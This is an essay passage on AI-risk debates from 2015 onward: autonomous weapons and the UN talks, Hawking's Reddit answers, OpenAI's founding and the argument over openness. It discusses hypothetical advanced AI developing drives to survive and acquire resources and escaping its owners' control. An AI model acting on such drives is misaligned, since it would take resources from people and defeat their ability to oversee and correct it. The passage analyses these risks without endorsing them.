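Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). Walsh answered some of his arguments fairly easily, including his claim that the real worry was sentient robots. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* raised harder objections in a written debate between Heather Roff of the United States, Monika Chansoria of India and Paulo Santos of Brazil.

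One objection to the letter was that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Evan Ackerman made this argument in IEEE Spectrum the week the letter came out, as Gizmodo reported, and added that nobody could prevent armed robots from existing. Chansoria applied the argument about civilians to terrorism, which had killed nearly 21,000 civilians and security personnel in India since 1988. She thought weapons that could strike terrorists while sparing nearby civilians would deserve serious consideration.

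Roff replied by quoting Russell's remark that "combatant" is "not a visual category". People without uniforms become legitimate targets because of what they do, and a camera cannot reliably recognise that. Santos pointed out that software might eventually match faces better than people can, but matching a face helps only if somebody has already correctly decided that the person is a legitimate target.

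Chansoria was more convincing about places with few or no civilians, where an autonomous weapon might attack tanks in a desert or submarines at sea. A complete ban would rule out those uses. Still, the arms race argument does not depend on the weapons being inaccurate, because a weapon that can reliably tell civilians from soldiers would also suit a warlord who wants to kill civilians.

Santos objected that nobody could verify a ban. He had signed the letter because, as a pacifist, he would sign any letter against weapons. A drone controlled by a person and one controlled by software can look the same, and a person may be watching the screen in both cases, so inspectors would have trouble establishing whether the person or the software chooses the target. Santos also thought that any laboratory for intelligent robotics could build a crude autonomous weapon within weeks, though it wouldn't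 be able to climb stairs. He expected a ban to drive the work underground, and preferred strict regulation that held whoever ordered a weapon's use responsible for what it did.

Roff answered that governments had banned blinding lasers before anyone used them, and that scientists and the chemical industry had supported the ban on chemical weapons. The laser comparison does not address Santos's point, because a blinding laser is a distinct device that leaves blinded victims as evidence, while autonomy is a feature that an army can add to many existing weapons. Walsh's argument about stigma is better because it does not require inspectors, but people still have to discover violations. Santos's own proposal has the same difficulty. He admitted that the world might never hear of cases in which autonomous weapons killed innocent people.

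Roff supported a ban, but she asked what "select" meant in the US Defense Department's definition of autonomous weapons, which was much like the letter's. If a weapon selects a target by sensing it and firing, then torpedoes, sea mines and cruise missiles are autonomous. But if a person described the target in advance, Roff argued, the person has selected it and the weapon is only automatic. By that test, the letter's example of a quadcopter searching for people who meet "pre-defined criteria" is not an autonomous weapon. Roff wanted to ban weapons that learn and change their sub-goals while in use, and to regulate automatic ones. Her distinction is clearer than the letter's, but a ban based on it might leave the armed quadcopter legal.

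The word "offensive" is also a problem. Walsh cited the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun in the Korean demilitarised zone with an automatic mode, to show that robots could already kill without human intervention. A gun guarding a border is presumably defensive, so the ban he wanted might well have allowed it. Russell later distinguished weapons by whether they target people. He wrote that antimissile systems are autonomous but attack missiles.

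### The predictions and the talks since 2015

The signatories were right that the weapons were feasible within years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in some conflict zones, though not widely. Activists have little reason to understate the problem, so their claim that use is not yet wide is believable. Autonomous weapons had therefore not become the new Kalashnikovs eleven years after the letter, although the signatories never gave a date. They are hard to count because, as Santos said, an autonomous drone can look just like a piloted one.

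Fortune (2017) judged in August of that year that an arms race in autonomous weapons was "arguably already underway", and named Raytheon, Dassault, MiG and BAE Systems as companies selling or developing such weapons or their precursors.

Fortune was reporting on a follow-up letter to the UN, signed mostly by founders and heads of robotics and AI companies, including Musk. Gibbs covered it for The Guardian that month under the headline "Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots". The signatories implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) does not contain the word "ban". The organisers were partly responsible for the headline's stronger wording, because their press release asked for a ban, as the World Economic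 Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) noted.

The signatories also regretted that the UN's new expert group had cancelled its first meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. The talks remained slow, although support for new rules grew. Five states had urged a ban at the first UN meeting in 2014. By April 2018 the number was 26, including China, according to the Arms Control Association. Amnesty International UK counted 68 countries in favour of a legal instrument when a later round ended without agreement. Britain still opposed a ban, which it had called unnecessary in 2015. Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots* quotes the government's later argument that a ban would "prejudice legitimate technological advances".

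On 21 November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to start by the end of the year. Tegmark complained that states had settled for talking about the issue for a 14th year. The convention works by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it, including those with the most advanced weapons, can block an agreement.

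A reply to Russell in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recommended the less ambitious aim of limiting the spread of autonomous weapons, as governments have done with nuclear ones. It argued that major powers rarely give up an important military technology that they cannot replace. They might accept limits on its spread more easily. But limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has depended heavily on controlling scarce materials, and the 2015 signatories were worried about autonomous weapons because they don't require such materials.

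## October to December: Hawking's answers on Reddit and the founding of OpenAI

On 27 July, the day The Guardian published Gibbs's report on the weapons letter, Hawking began taking questions on the discussion site Reddit in an AMA, short for "Ask Me Anything". Guests usually type their answers live, but Hawking could not type quickly, so the moderators of the site's science forum split the session in two. According to their explanation, archived in Hawking's *Science AMA Series* (2023), users would post questions and vote for their favourites, Hawking would choose which to answer, and the moderators would paste in the answers when he had finished. Users posted over 9,000 questions in a week, which made the session the third-largest AMA in Reddit's history, according to KSL's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA*. The answers appeared on 8 October.

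The telecoms company Nokia and the magazine Wired sponsored the session as part of a campaign called #maketechhuman. Their press release, *Nokia & WIRED Announce First Ever reddit AMA With Stephen Hawking* (2015), opens with a version of Hawking's 2014 remark that AI could spell the end of the human race. The sponsors also wrote that the January letter had implored researchers to balance the benefits of AI with the risks, but the letter was much milder than that.

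When the moderators posted the answers, they reminded readers what else Hawking had been doing since July, beginning with The Guardian's headline about the weapons letter and a passage from Gibbs's article. But *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), which reprinted six exchanges about AI for FLI, includes none about weapons. Gibbs had connected the weapons letter to Hawking's warnings about extinction, and the moderators' introduction probably encouraged readers to do the same.

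### Hawking's argument

The first question came from a teacher of AI who had "The Terminator Conversation" with every class. The teacher told students that the media exaggerated the dangers. Software, the teacher said, had no motives or evil morality and merely optimised a function that people had written, if ruthlessly. The real danger was that complex code, which nobody fully understood, behaved unpredictably in unusual cases.

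Hawking agreed that the media "often misrepresent what is actually said" and wrote, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He said a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with theirs. He compared this to someone running a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants.

The teacher and Hawking described the software in much the same way but drew different conclusions. The teacher was reassured by its lack of malice. Hawking thought this made no difference, since the engineer in his example has no malice either and the ants still drown. A cleverer engineer would not necessarily save them, because the ants count for nothing in the plan.

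This does not explain why an AI's goals would conflict with what people need, and two people raised that question. One asked whether an AI would have the will to survive that evolution gave living things. The other, a biologist, argued that organisms take over as much as they can because they have been selected for reproduction over billions of years, and that a machine has no such history.

Hawking gave them almost the same answer. He accepted that an AI designed by people could in principle have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that an extremely intelligent system would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources "as a step toward accomplishing whatever goal it has". People might then lose resources to it. Muehlhauser had made the same argument in December 2014, but Hawking had not made it in his BBC interview that month.

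The argument is good, but "whatever goal it has" is too broad. The argument assumes a system that makes plans about the world outside itself and can always do a little better with more time or energy. A chess program has a goal and plays better than any human, but it does not resist being closed, because it evaluates only chess moves. Hawking limited his claim to extremely intelligent systems, which are more likely to make wider plans. The biologist had also asked why the danger should outweigh the benefits of creating "a sort of benevolent God", and Hawking did not answer that.

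Another questioner doubted that anything could become more intelligent than its creator. Hawking replied that humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. These are weak examples, because apes did not design humans and Einstein's parents did not design his brain. Hawking made a better argument in the rest of his answer. He wrote that the important point would come when an AI became better than people at designing AI, and that the resulting intelligence explosion might produce machines that exceed humans in intelligence by more than humans exceed snails.

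A recent graduate in AI asked whether Hawking was worried about current systems or the distant future, and he said the future. AI researchers did not agree on when human-level AI would arrive, and he told readers not to trust anyone who was sure that it would, or would not, arrive in their lifetime. Because the research might take decades, he wanted it to start at once rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". Strong AI means AI at the human level or above.

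Hawking also wrote that such AI was likely to be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". This is more balanced than his 2014 remark, which mentioned only the worst. He gave no reason for ruling out something in between, although most powerful technologies have had mixed results.

In his answer about automation, Hawking said everyone could live in "luxurious leisure" if machines produced everything people needed and their owners shared the wealth. But most people could end up miserably poor if the owners successfully lobbied against redistribution. He thought the trend was towards the second outcome, with technology increasing inequality. This risk did not depend on superintelligence, and, as with autonomous weapons, aligning the machines' goals with their owners' would not prevent it.

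The Independent quoted the answers at length but left out Hawking's complaint about the media. Its headline began "Artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever", whereas Hawking had written that people would be "in trouble". The article also described the danger as machines killing people by accident, which doesn't quite match the anthill example, because an engineer may know that the ants are there. Another Independent article, *Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA*, led with a joke.

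So Hawking had some reason to complain. But journalists had not invented his remark about the end of the human race, and his own sponsors were still using it to advertise the session.

### OpenAI's announcement

On 11 December Musk and others announced OpenAI, a new AI laboratory. According to OpenAI (2015), it was a non-profit company that aimed to develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk co-chaired it with Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher from Google, became research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the January letter, was an adviser.

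The donors included Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman, Amazon's cloud-computing business and the Indian technology company Infosys. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" in the next few years.

The founders said very little about danger in their announcement. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", but did not mention extinction or any programme of safety research. They also wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced* on FLI's website, and the blogger Durusau (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI*, both reproduced this wording on the day of the announcement.

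The version on OpenAI's website in 2026 has "as possible", without "safely". The missing word is poor evidence that OpenAI cared less about safety as it grew, because the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander was already quoting the sentence without it on 17 December 2015. Either somebody at OpenAI changed it within a week, or Alexander misquoted it and the change came later.

The announcement was also fairly cautious about openness. OpenAI would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents. Google, Facebook and Microsoft were already publishing much of their AI research. Altman went much further in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy. He said anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

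The money got most of the attention. In Fortune, Higginbotham (2015) wrote that "several technology giants" had banded together to "invest $1 billion", although most of the named donors were individuals, and donors to a non-profit don't own a share of it. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* quoted the sentence with "safely" in it. It also said there had been little practical effort to address the dangers of superintelligent AI, though FLI had announced its 37 grants five months earlier.

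### Whether openness makes AI safer

Musk told Levy that some people wanted many AIs and others wanted a small number, and that many was probably better. Levy asked whether this would help "Dr. Evil", a villain who could use OpenAI's work like anybody else. Altman answered that society copes with bad people because most people are good and can act together to contain them. He said that many AIs would stop the occasional bad one in the same way, but that nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or a villain took it over.

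This works only if the AIs are about equally powerful and their owners can control them. Alexander attacked both assumptions in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about, because anyone who could control the first superintelligence would already have solved the hardest problem. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because there is less work to do. The hope was that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and get far enough ahead to have time for testing. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the AI and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

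Alexander compared this to an imaginary group of idealists in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine, and send instructions to every household. The bomb destroys the hemisphere if its builder makes a small mistake.

He accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. Many AIs of similar ability would then exist, and it would matter who owned them. He was more worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human intelligence within weeks. Others would have little time to build a rival, and tests on the cow-level system might not show how the later one would behave.

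Alexander's evidence for a hard takeoff came partly from evolution. Getting from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears took about 20 million years, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. The comparison is not very convincing, because much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from people accumulating knowledge while their brains changed little. AI has since improved over years, not weeks, which fits Altman's assumptions better than Alexander's, though it does not rule out a sudden jump later.

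Alexander also wrongly assumed that Dr. Amoral could run the program after downloading it. According to OpenAI (2024), its founders had realised by early 2017 that human-level AI would need computing power costing billions of dollars a year. Most careless people couldn't afford that, though a careless company or government still could.

Alexander's doubts about control do not depend on speed, and they are the strongest part of the essay. The many AIs Altman envisions can restrain a dangerous one only if they do what their owners want. If nobody knows how to ensure that, distributing AI widely gives more people AIs they may be unable to control.

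OpenAI's leaders quickly accepted some of this in private. In early January 2016 somebody sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, and Musk forwarded it to the other founders. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become "less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though for the time being sharing helped them recruit researchers. Musk answered "Yup". Altman had told Levy weeks earlier that everything would be available to everyone.

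Safety researchers continued to disagree about openness. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create human-level AI, and asked which parts of the research should be open and which closed. This is more useful than asking whether AI should be open, because a laboratory could, for instance, publish a method for testing whether a system is safe without publishing the system.

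### The $1 billion and the lawsuit

Most of the $1 billion pledged never reached the non-profit. By 2024 it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, about $135 million in total, according to OpenAI.

Altman and Brockman had originally planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", suggested announcing $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI published the email while Musk was suing it, so it had an obvious reason to choose messages that embarrassed him, but the email shows that the founders chose the figure partly for its effect on the public. Newspapers put the figure in their headlines. The headline sum for Musk's donation to FLI had also been much larger than the amount spent at first.

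In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed creating a for-profit company. According to call notes published by OpenAI, Musk said they needed to change the structure without losing the "moral high ground". By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted majority ownership and control, the others refused, and he left in February 2018. That December he told them by email that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, controlled by the non-profit. Musk later sued over the change, and in February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets, which the board rejected, according to *Musk Complicates OpenAI’s Plan*. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept control and about a quarter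 of the shares. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit, according to Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

### "Robot panic peaked in 2015"

The Guardian ended the year with an article by Charles Arthur headlined "Robot panic peaked in 2015 – so where will AI go next?" Robohub's *Robot panic peaked in 2015* (2015) linked to it on 28 December, with a summary about making sure that machines are "friends rather than foes". Hawking had tried to steer readers away from such language in October with his example of an engineer who is neither a friend nor a foe of the ants. His point appeared in a Guardian headline the following summer. CHAI's *The Rise of Robots* (2016), a notice from an AI safety centre at Berkeley, gives the title of Olivia Solon's article as "The Rise of Robots: Forget Evil AI – the Real Risk is Far More Insidious".

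Nobody could have known in December 2015 whether the panic had peaked, and the headline was wrong as a claim about the amount of coverage. Nguyen and Hekman analysed 3,098 articles about AI that The Guardian, The New York Times, Wired and Gizmodo published between January 2010 and May 2021. The four outlets' combined number of articles per year nearly quadrupled from 2010 to 2015 and kept rising until 2018, then began to fall.

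OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, collected 1,682 headlines about AI from ten newspapers in the six months before the release and the six months after. The number rose from 273 to 1,409. The Guardian's count rose 4.93-fold, from 54 to about 266. Jones had found only 68 Guardian articles in all of 2014, even though he searched the full text. Sanguinetti and Palomo searched only headlines, but their search terms also included "AI" and product names such as ChatGPT.

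But Arthur's headline was about panic, which is harder to measure than the number of articles. Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage became more critical over the decade, and that more than half of the articles mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cyberattacks and disinformation. Biased data came up most often. Extinction was not one of the four, so fear of robots may have declined after 2015 while other worries grew.

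Sanguinetti and Palomo tried to measure anxiety directly. They scored each headline on nine features, including whether AI was the subject of the sentence, whether the verb described a human action, and whether the headline mentioned a danger such as machines escaping control. The Guardian had the second-highest score of the ten newspapers over the year, but its score fell by 6.23% after ChatGPT appeared, even as it published far more about AI. The score also depends on features such as pronouns and ease of reading, which have more to do with attracting clicks than with fear. The study covers only headlines from June 2022 to May 2023, so it cannot show whether The Guardian's headlines were more alarming in 2015.
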